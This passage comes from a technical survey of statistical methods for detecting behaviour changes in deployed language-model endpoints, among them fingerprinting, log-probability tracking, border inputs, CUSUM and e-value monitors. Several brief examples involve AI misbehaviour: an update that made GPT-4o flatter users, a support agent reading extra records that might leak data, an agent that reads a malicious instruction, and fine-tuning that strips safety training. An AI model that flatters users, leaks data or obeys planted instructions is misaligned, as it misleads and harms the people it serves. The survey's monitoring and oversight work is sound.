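5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the real one.

If the model hasn't changed, the labels are arbitrary, and the real split should look like a random one. When there are several prompts, the operator shuffles answers to the same prompt only with each other.

If the company in the earlier example graded 20 answers from each month, it would have 12 full, 6 partial and 2 refused in April, and 16, 2 and 2 in June. About 31% of all possible shuffles would give a divergence of 0.048 bits or more, so the company would have no good evidence of a change. With 100 answers from each month in the same proportions, only one or two shuffles in a thousand would give a divergence that large.

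The shuffling assumes that the answers within a group are interchangeable, but ordinary differences between days can break that assumption. To reduce this problem, the company can spread each sample over several days and shuffle whole days instead of single answers.

### A certain change can be a small one

The p-value depends on both the size of the change and the number of answers. Suppose the shares had moved only from 60%, 30% and 10% to 61%, 29% and 10%. The divergence would be about 0.00009 bits, about 500 times smaller than before. But with 50,000 answers from each month, the p-value would again be one or two in a thousand. The company could be equally certain of both changes but would probably care only about the larger one. A monitor should therefore report the divergence as well as the p-value.

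Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Their test flagged 11 as differing from the weights Meta had published. They then estimated how large the differences were. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 away from Meta's, about as far as Llama-3 8B is from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Even a large distance between two endpoints does not necessarily mean a difference in the quality of their work. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between distance and the difference in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.39$). One of the largest distances was between an endpoint that wrote incorrect code and a quantised model that wrote nonsense, although both failed nearly every task.

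### Stability Monitor

An audit like that covers a single point in time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which repeats the comparison every few hours. It runs a fixed set of prompts repeatedly, sending an endpoint 800 short requests in total and asking for only a few tokens each time. An embedding model converts the answers into vectors, which together form the endpoint's fingerprint.

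To compare two fingerprints, the monitor computes the energy distance for each prompt, adds up the distances, and runs a permutation test on the total, shuffling within each prompt. It compares each new fingerprint with the first, which serves as a fixed baseline.

At six fingerprints a day, a 5% false positive rate would mean a false alarm about every three days. The monitor therefore combines the p-values over time using e-values, a measure of evidence designed for repeated testing. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the monitor reports a change and uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

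Leshin and colleagues validated the monitor on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and making one change at a time.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantisation | 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

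The exception makes sense, since a slightly lower temperature doesn't change which answers are most common and makes them only a little more frequent. The test collected 18 fingerprints in 18 hours, but at one every four hours this would take three days. The monitor raised one alert for each change and none before or after. That is encouraging, but a few short experiments can't establish a false positive rate for months of use.

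They then monitored several providers serving the same open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered no alerts, while nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra did. Each provider's fingerprints resembled its own earlier ones more than other providers', so the method could also identify which provider was answering. In December, the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

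The DeepInfra result may have arisen because requests went to a shifting mix of machines, so that no single fingerprint captured the endpoint's full range of behaviour. The company probably didn't replace the model several times a day. If the mix of machines was the cause, the endpoint was unstable but had not diverged in any lasting way. A baseline that pooled fingerprints from several days would help to distinguish instability from lasting divergence, but monitoring would take longer to start.

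### Log-probability tracking

Stability Monitor needs hundreds of requests because each answer reveals only which token the model picked. Logprobs carry more information per request. Chauvin and colleagues, whose baseline is the average logprob of each candidate first token, compare the old and new averages directly. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the old and new averages for token $i$, and there are $n$ tokens, the test statistic is

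$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

A permutation test turns $S$ into a p-value as before.

They built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method can detect. It takes an open model and makes 58 altered versions of it by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They did this with five models and compared three methods, using ten answers per prompt from each version.

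| Method | What it compares | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall lead in accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Log-probability tracking also detected smaller changes. It reliably detected the loss of about one in a thousand of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required a loss of one in sixteen and Model Equality Testing a loss of half. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model very little.

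The yearly costs are for one answer per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1 prices. The AUROC figures are based on ten new answers, so a user who pays $0.14 a year has to wait ten hours for a test of that quality.

They monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. They had no confirmed record of when a model had really changed, so they made the alarm rule strict. It required both a jump of 12 standard deviations from one day to the next and $S$ greater than 1.0.

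That threshold is high enough to miss a change that most users would consider large. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The logprobs move by 0.41 and 1.39, so if these are the only two tokens, $S$ is 0.90, which is below the threshold.

Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay fixed. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints triggered an alarm. Ristea and Mavroudis, who studied different endpoints and periods, did find unstable labels. OpenAI may often change its systems in ways that hardly affect the answers, or the alarm rule may have been too strict to detect the changes.

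The method works only while providers allow one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed B3IT in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). The method looks for "border inputs", which are prompts where a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens.

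Suppose the model's scores for the two tokens differ by $\delta$. At temperature $T$, it picks the higher-scoring token with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

At a tie, $\delta$ is 0 and $p$ is 50%. If very slight fine-tuning raises $\delta$ to 0.01, $p$ rises to 50.2% at temperature 1, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect reliably. The same change in $\delta$ raises $p$ to 73% at temperature 0.01 and to 99.995% at 0.001.

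A low temperature helps only near a tie. If $\delta$ starts at 1 and moves to 1.01, a model at temperature 0.01 gives the same answer practically every time, both before and after. To see why in general, divide the effect of a small change in $\delta$ on $p$, which is $p(1-p)/T$, by the random spread of a single answer, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The result is a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{T}.$$

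At a tie this equals $1/(2T)$, which grows without limit as the temperature falls. Away from a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T$, so the ratio falls to zero. The paper proves a version of this for any number of tokens.

Exact ties would almost never occur with perfectly precise arithmetic, but rounding creates them. When there is a tie, the changing order of additions on a busy server determines which option the model picks. This randomness is useful here, although it makes other monitors less reliable.

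B3IT finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. On most of the endpoints tested, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests. B3IT then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as the baseline.

Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If a border input used to produce two tokens equally often, all three answers would match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is one in 1,024, so such a result would very likely mean that something has changed.

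On an expanded version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, the next-best method that reads only text, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Log-probability tracking costs $0.14 a year for one request an hour, or about $1.40 for a fresh set of ten requests every hour, so doing without logprobs adds surprisingly little to the cost.

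In a live test, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One provider, Together AI, confirms one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

A search of 131 endpoints, which left out expensive models, found cheap border inputs on only 76% of them. Border inputs are also specific to one model, so the operator may have to look for new ones after each change.

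### Swapped models and partial changes

TinyChange tests for very small changes, but a customer may worry more about paying for one model and getting another. This is a particular risk with relays, which resell access to other companies' models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and which ones they choose most often differs from one model to the next.

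They used five such prompts, with 50 answers to each, on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, which is cheap for an occasional check, but hourly audits would cost $26 to $420 a year.

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Suppose a fault moves the graded answers from 60%, 30% and 10% to 80%, 10% and 10%, but only on 16% of requests. The overall shares become 63.2%, 26.8% and 10%, and the divergence is about 0.001 bits, compared with 0.048 if the fault affected every request. The company would need roughly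 50 times as many answers to be equally sure of a change.

Once a test has found a difference, Miao and colleagues find the mixture of known models that best explains the answers and use it to estimate what share of requests went to a substitute model. This worked well in simulations, but it assumes that the substitute is one of the known models and that the relay treats test prompts the same as other prompts.

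### Changed or worse

All these monitors can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether the change does any harm. Border inputs are an extreme case, because they reveal differences far too small for a user to notice. Miao and colleagues also found that changing an endpoint's settings can make it fail their test even though the model is the same.

Whether a change is harmful can also depend on the user. In Chen and colleagues' study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. The update would have broken software that ran the output directly but helped a programmer who copied the code by hand.

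One way to start judging a change, rather than only measuring its size, is to identify the requests whose outcomes changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests for which a new version chooses a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a human. The framework treats these requests as ones to inspect, not as failures, since an update may improve the outcome. The measure also detects changes that leave the overall shares the same, such as when a model still refuses 10% of requests but a different 10%.

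Some outcomes will change by chance, so the operator also needs to run the old version twice and compare the results. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

If the answers can be scored, a test can check directly whether the model has become worse. The test in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives both versions of the model the same questions and counts only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If neither version is better, each should be right on about half of these questions.

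Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 70% to 68% between two versions of a model. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is weak evidence of a decline. Comparing the versions question by question can give stronger evidence. If the new version fails 60 questions that the old one passed, and passes 40 that the old one failed, chance would produce a split at least that unfavourable only 2.8% of the time. With enough questions, Kübler and colleagues could confirm an accuracy loss of 0.3 percentage points.

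Such a test can still miss a harm that its questions don't cover. In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Measuring the distance between free-text answers from before and after the update would probably have revealed a change, but would not have identified flattery as the reason.

An operator therefore needs scored tests for the harms it worries about, and a cheap monitor can indicate when to run them. The two live studies by Chauvin's group found between 1 and 2.5 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a scored test that costs hundreds of dollars a year to run hourly would cost very little if run only after each alert.

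## Raising the alarm early without too many false alarms

A permutation test compares two samples once, but a monitor repeats the comparison for as long as the endpoint is in use, so the false positive rate of a single test is a poor guide to how often the monitor will raise a false alarm.

### Repeated tests and many features

If the company tests fresh answers every hour at a false positive rate of 5% and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ hours is $1 - 0.95^n$. That is 71% after a day and 99.98% after a week. With a stricter rate of 0.1% per test, the first false alarm comes after about six weeks on average, but the chance of at least one in a year is still 99.98%. If the company instead retests a growing pool of answers, a false alarm takes longer to appear because the tests reuse many of the same answers, but with a fixed threshold one will eventually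 come.

Watching many features also makes a false alarm more likely within a single check. With 50 independent features and a false positive rate of 1% each, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. With 272 features, the number in the coding-agent study, it would be 94%. Real features are correlated (more tool calls usually mean more tokens), so false alarms tend to occur together, and fewer checks have one than if the features were independent.

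The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. At 0.02% each, 50 features together raise a false alarm in at most 1% of checks, whether or not they are independent. The correction also reduces sensitivity. For a feature that follows a bell curve, the threshold rises from 2.6 to 3.7 standard deviations.

### The CUSUM rule

A limit of 3 standard deviations treats each day separately, so a long run of slightly high days never adds up to an alarm. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the small excesses together. If $z_t$ is the day's deviation from the baseline in standard deviations, then

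$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

starting from zero, with an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed catches falls. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one standard deviation that means $k = 0.5$, and a common choice of limit is $h = 5$.

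On normal days $z_t$ averages zero, so the sum tends to lose 0.5 a day until it reaches the floor. After a rise of one standard deviation it gains 0.5 a day on average, and needs about ten days to reach 5. Here is how that might look if the support agent's reads rose from 3.0 per ticket to around 3.3:

| Day | Records per ticket | $z_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3.48 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
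| 3 | 2.91 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.57 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.12 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 3.63 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 3.30 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 3.39 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes on the ninth day, although no single day came near 3.9, the limit of 3 standard deviations. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives the average number of observations before an alarm under each rule:

| Shift (standard deviations) | 3-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM |
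|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the simple limit, with slightly fewer false alarms. The simple limit takes 44 days on average because only about 2.3% of days, or one in 44, cross it after such a shift. SigmaXL, another statistics package, gives the same CUSUM delay. CUSUM is no faster when the shift is large. After a shift of 3 standard deviations, for example, half of all days cross the simple limit, so the average wait is two days.

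CUSUM also helps detect the slow drift that the moving baseline missed. With a fixed baseline and no noise, it raises an alarm on day 15, compared with day 30 for the simple limit.

Lecture notes from the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) describe the rule with $k$ at half the shift as optimal, meaning that no other chart with the same average time to a false alarm detects that shift sooner. This assumes independent observations and a known baseline. An error of a quarter of a standard deviation in the baseline's average has the same effect as a real shift of that size and cuts the average time to a false alarm from 465 observations to 139. Errors that large are common if the baseline comes from only 16 days, because the standard error of the average is then a quarter of a standard deviation.

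Correcting for false alarms across many features delays detection less with CUSUM than with a simple limit. With 50 independent features at the settings above, some feature would raise a false alarm about every nine checks. By a standard approximation, raising $h$ from 5 to about 9 restores the original interval between false alarms and lengthens the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10 observations to 18. The same correction would raise the simple limit from 3 standard deviations to about 4, and its delay from 44 observations to about 850.

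Factories have long used CUSUM charts, which have an international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2021). In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes applying rules of this kind to a score computed from each interaction with a language model, such as whether the model refused. CUSUM also raises false alarms, and an operator who checks hourly should expect one about every 19 days.

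### Evidence that can be checked at any time

E-values can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't.

A result called Ville's inequality states that, if nothing has changed, the chance that this wealth $E_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$:

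$$P\left(E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, imagine many gamblers who each start with $1 and stop if they reach $100. If more than 1% of them reached $100, their average wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who sets the alarm at 100 can therefore check the evidence after every answer, and stop at any time, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

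Suppose a model normally refuses 5% of requests, and the company wants to detect a rise to 10%. A refusal is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each refusal multiplies the evidence by $0.10/0.05 = 2$. Each other answer multiplies it by $0.90/0.95 = 0.947$. If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0.947 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If the rate has risen to 10%, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

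$$0.10\ln 2 + 0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} = 0.02065$$

per answer. Reaching 100 takes $\ln 100 / 0.02065$, or about 223 answers at this average growth. Actual waits vary a lot, with a standard deviation of roughly 160 answers.

This calculation also explains why $k$ is set to $\delta/2$ in CUSUM. For a feature that follows a bell curve, the logarithm of the evidence for a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations changes by $\delta(z_t - \delta/2)$ with each observation. CUSUM with $k = \delta/2$ therefore adds up the same evidence, but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

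The guarantee depends on the baseline being right. If the normal refusal rate is really 6%, the bet is no longer fair, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm can be as high as 9% instead of 1%. Dependence between answers can also undermine the guarantee, a danger Xie stresses for systems that hold conversations. A user who repeats a refused request three times would multiply the evidence by eight, although only one user's behaviour has changed. Counting one answer per user, or sending fixed test prompts, reduces this problem.

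The company can also bet on the wrong change. If refusals rise only to 7%, the evidence in the example tends to shrink, because the bet gains on average only when the rate is above 7.2%. The company can hedge by averaging the e-values from several bets, because the average is also an e-value. If it splits the initial $1 equally between two bets, such as one on a rise and one on a fall, the winning bet takes about 34 more answers to raise the alarm. Splitting the $1 equally among bets on 50 features adds about 189 answers.

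The monitor can also learn which bets to place, as Richter, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Their test gives the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and scores each answer for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers which scores distinguish the versions, then bets on the next batch. The limit on the false alarm rate still holds because each bet is fixed before the network receives that batch's scores.

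Fine-tuning removed the safety training from three open models, producing ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and it needed fewer answers for more distant versions. False positives stayed below the 5% target. The test also has a tolerance setting, which reduces the winnings so that the evidence grows only when the difference exceeds a chosen size. This helps avoid alarms about changes that are certain but trivial.

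Stability Monitor's 18-fingerprint delay for a small temperature change was the time its e-values took to reach the threshold.

### Conformal test martingales

The refusal example needs only one number from the baseline. For a feature such as reply length, a fair bet seems to require the whole baseline distribution, which nobody knows exactly. Conformal test martingales avoid this requirement by betting on ranks. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like wealth in a fair game.) *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure.

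1. Give each answer a score for how unusual it is, such as how far its length is from the typical length.
2. Find the conformal p-value $p$, which is roughly the share of all scores, stored and new, that are at least as high as the new one. If nothing has changed, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. Multiply the evidence by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is −1 for a bet on small values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet.
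4. Raise an alarm when the evidence reaches the threshold, such as 100.

If 4 of 99 stored scores are higher than the new one, $p$ is about 0.045, and a bet on small values multiplies the evidence by 1.455. If $p$ is 0.9, the same bet multiplies it by 0.6. Under normal behaviour, the multiplier averages 1, whatever the distribution of reply lengths.

In the usual version, each new score joins the stored ones, so new behaviour gradually comes to count as normal, as with a moving baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found that such martingales consistently detected only sharp shifts. Even after a detectable shift, the evidence could later fall.

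A fixed reference set avoids this, but a finite set gives slightly wrong ranks, and a gambler could profit from the errors even if nothing had changed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a remedy from earlier work that reduces the payout of every bet according to the largest plausible error in the ranks. In the simplest version, this error at 95% confidence is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ for $n$ reference scores, which is 0.136 for 100 scores and 0.043 for 1,000. A steady bet makes money only if the average rank moves by more than this. If the scores follow a bell curve, a monitor with 100 reference scores can't be relied on to detect a shift smaller than about half a standard deviation, however long it runs. With 1,000 scores, the limit is about 0.15 standard deviations.

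### Changes that come late

Long periods of normal behaviour can delay a later alarm. Even when the average multiplier is 1, the evidence usually shrinks during these periods, while a few rare large increases keep the average up. In the refusal example, 10,000 normal answers typically reduce the evidence to about $10^{-73}$. If refusals then rise to 10%, it takes about 8,100 answers to bring the evidence back to 1, and another 223 to reach 100.

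CUSUM's floor removes this delay because the evidence can never fall below its starting value. However, it also weakens the guarantee from a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm to an average of at least 100 answers before one. In this example, the real average would be several thousand. Monitors that combine e-values with restarts in this way are called e-detectors.

Liu and colleagues keep the stronger guarantee by dividing the initial $1 among gamblers who start at different times, with smaller shares for later starts. Each gambler holds its share in cash until its turn, so one who starts just after the change has lost nothing by then. With this division, the alarm in the refusal example would come about 900 answers after the change, instead of about 8,300. They also proved that for any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the delay must grow at least in proportion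 to the logarithm of the time before the change.

The new method was tested on an image classifier's uncertainty about each picture. The first 8,000 images were clean, and the rest were badly corrupted. With 1,000 reference images, the new method's median delay in detecting the change was 51 images, against 245 for the earlier taxed method. The new method detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the older ones detected none that quickly. All methods kept false alarms below the 5% target, except that the standard conformal martingale reached 10% in tests with 4,000 reference images.

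For an endpoint that a company will monitor for years, occasional false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for faster detection. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) accepts this trade-off, using e-detectors for text and images. One test used notes that an AI system drafted in a hospital's rheumatology department, together with the doctors' edits, from 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned where to bet detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure, at the same nominal false alarm rate. They needed only 30 examples of normal behaviour, although the mathematical guarantee is exact only as that number approaches infinity.

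Choosing a measure in advance was hard even when the researchers knew what would change. In another test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. A fixed monitor that looked for reviews similar to a description of ambience was slow to detect the change. A monitor that let a language model propose yes-or-no questions soon found the right question, and was almost as fast as a monitor built with knowledge of the reviews after the change.

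### Alarms only for harmful changes

All these rules raise an alarm about any sufficiently large change in the feature. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead proposed testing for harmful changes, meaning those that increase the system's error rate. Their method tracks the average error since deployment and calculates a lower limit for it that holds at all times with high probability. It raises an alarm only when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit for the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

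The obstacle is that someone has to label which answers were wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) estimates the errors instead, but this relies on assumptions about the estimates that are hard to verify. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many produced by another model, and uses the human-labelled cases to measure and correct the bias in the other model's labels.

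They tested this on a small language model that answered questions. Each step supplied one question with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, they fed the model harder questions. Its average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used only the human labels. In a separate comparison of labelling models, the average alarm came earlier, at step 450, with GPT-4.1. False alarms stayed below the 15% target.

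A delay of 220 steps after the average passed the limit, or 300 after the change, is not very early. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, which dilutes new errors with old successes. If the error rate had jumped to the same level after 2,000 good steps instead of 200, the average would have taken about 800 steps to pass the limit, not 80. Restarting the average regularly would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

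*WATCH* uses conformal martingales to separate mild changes from harmful ones. When the inputs change, it gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new inputs, and raises an alarm only if the prediction errors still look abnormal. In a test on medical spending data, a change in the mix of patients did not make the predictions less reliable. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but *WATCH* didn't. When the relationship between patients and spending changed, *WATCH* took about 115 observations to raise an alarm, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 475 to 537. The chance of ever raising a false alarm was set at 1% for both methods. The systems in these tests were ordinary predictors, whose errors are much easier to score than an agent's.

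The choice of error score also matters, because a test for harm based on customer ratings would miss the support agent's extra record reads in June.

### Signs that might come before a change

Every method so far detects a change after it has begun. Researchers in ecology and climate science have looked for signs that come earlier, especially critical slowing down. A system that is approaching a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a fraction $a$ of each disturbance remains at the next step, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ arrives at every step. The variance of the system's state is then

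$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1 - a^2},$$

and its autocorrelation, the correlation between one step and the next, is $a$. As $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the general result: as $a$ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

Variance and autocorrelation can raise false alarms and can also miss real tipping points. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that both can rise without any tipping point if the noise itself is correlated and changes over time. A single shock, such as a severe drought, can also raise the variance, so *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation show similar trends. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts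 of a system can hide the warning signs, so their absence is not evidence of safety.

It isn't clear what would slow down in a language model. If a model has fixed weights and no memory between requests, a disturbance in one answer cannot carry over to the next. The idea is more plausible for agents that keep a memory or continue to learn, but even for them it is still largely a proposal.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested a different early-warning sign, statistics of the last layer's activations, in a small language model during further training, some of which damaged it. The alarms came 10 to 60 steps after the damaging training began, but their lead over the damage itself was "none that matters". In two of three trials, the detector also raised a false alarm on healthy training, after 140 and 240 steps.

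Other proposed signs come from Futurium, a discussion forum of the European Commission. Ruiz, in *Forensic Early-Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggests watching for contradictions between formats, such as a model's explanation and its code giving different answers, and for changes in how the model interprets an identical prompt. Ruiz also lists less consistent results on routine tasks, skipped reasoning steps, and loops in which the model keeps checking itself instead of doing the task. Koziol, in *Early Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Systems*, lists the same signs and calls them "observed". Neither contribution provides test data.

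The best-supported sign is a change in the meaning of a model's answers to fixed prompts, because monitors that compare such answers can detect model changes. Ruiz claims that this sign warns of worse to come, but those tests show only that the model has already changed. Self-checking is a doubtful sign, since many newer models routinely check their work. Contradictions between formats would be easy to test. An operator could ask for the same calculations in words and in code, record how often the results disagree, and see whether the rate rises before known failures. Comparison with later failures is essential because Ruiz argues that a model can become unstable while its answers still look correct.

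Even a well-tested behavioural sign could not warn of an abrupt change. If a provider replaces a model at noon, the answers at 11 am come from the old model working normally. Those answers would be just as likely if no replacement were planned, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds of one. Similarly, an agent's behaviour before it first reads a malicious instruction gives no warning of the change that follows. The provider's announcements might give advance notice of a replacement.

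## Explaining which features drive a deviation

When a monitor combines many features into one score, an alarm shows that behaviour has changed but not where to look. The operator needs to know which features moved, by how much, in which cases, and what probably caused the change. Recorded data can show the first three but usually not the cause, because different causes can produce the same data, as with the support agent's extra reads. To find the cause, someone has to run a further test, changing one thing and checking whether the deviation goes away.

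*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo et al., 2026) lists ten requirements for explaining a shift in a language model's behaviour. A customer who can only query the model through an endpoint can meet some of them, such as comparing both versions on the same prompts and checking that the explanation still holds when the prompts are reworded. Causal tests are harder, because the customer can change the prompt and its context but not the model's internals.

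### Splitting a divergence into its parts

Some deviation scores already contain the explanation. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one of them, because it is a sum over categories. For the answers graded in April and June, the categories contribute as follows:

| Answer | April | June | Contribution (bits) | Share of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 80% | 0.010 | 22% |
| Partial | 30% | 10% | 0.038 | 78% |
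| Refused | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0% |

Full and partial answers both moved by 20 percentage points, but partial answers account for most of the divergence. For modest changes, a category's contribution is roughly proportional to the square of its change, divided by its average share. Partial answers averaged 20% and full answers 70%, so the same change counts about 3.5 times as much for partial answers. This weighting is reasonable for deciding which month an answer came from, but the change in percentage points is a better measure of how many users are affected.

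*Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) applies the same sum to texts, with each word as a category. A contribution is never negative, and is zero only if the word's share stayed the same, so the operator has to report the direction of each change separately. With thousands of words, chance differences give almost every word some contribution even if the model is unchanged, and these contributions never cancel out. Shuffling the labels "old" and "new", as in a permutation test, shows how large a word's contribution tends to be by chance.

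The same approach can show which cases changed. Stability Monitor's total distance is a sum over prompts, so an operator can see which prompts' answers changed most.

### Shapley values

Many detectors combine features in ways that don't split neatly into a sum. Imagine one that scores the support agent's tickets on the number of records read and the length of the reply. It adds extra points when both are high, because an agent that looks up more data and also writes more may be leaking it. For one ticket in June, the score depends on which features have their June values and which have their usual spring values:

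| Features with June values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Records read | 4 |
| Reply length | 1 |
| Both | 9 |

How many of the 9 points belong to records read depends on which feature is changed first. Changing records read first adds 4 points, but changing it after reply length adds 8. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders. It gives 6 points to records read and 3 to reply length.

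In general, let $N$ be a set of $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the subset $S$ have their new values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to the total change in the score. A feature that never affects the score gets zero, and two features with the same effect get the same value. If two scores are added together, each feature's values for them add too. Only one way of dividing the total has all these properties.

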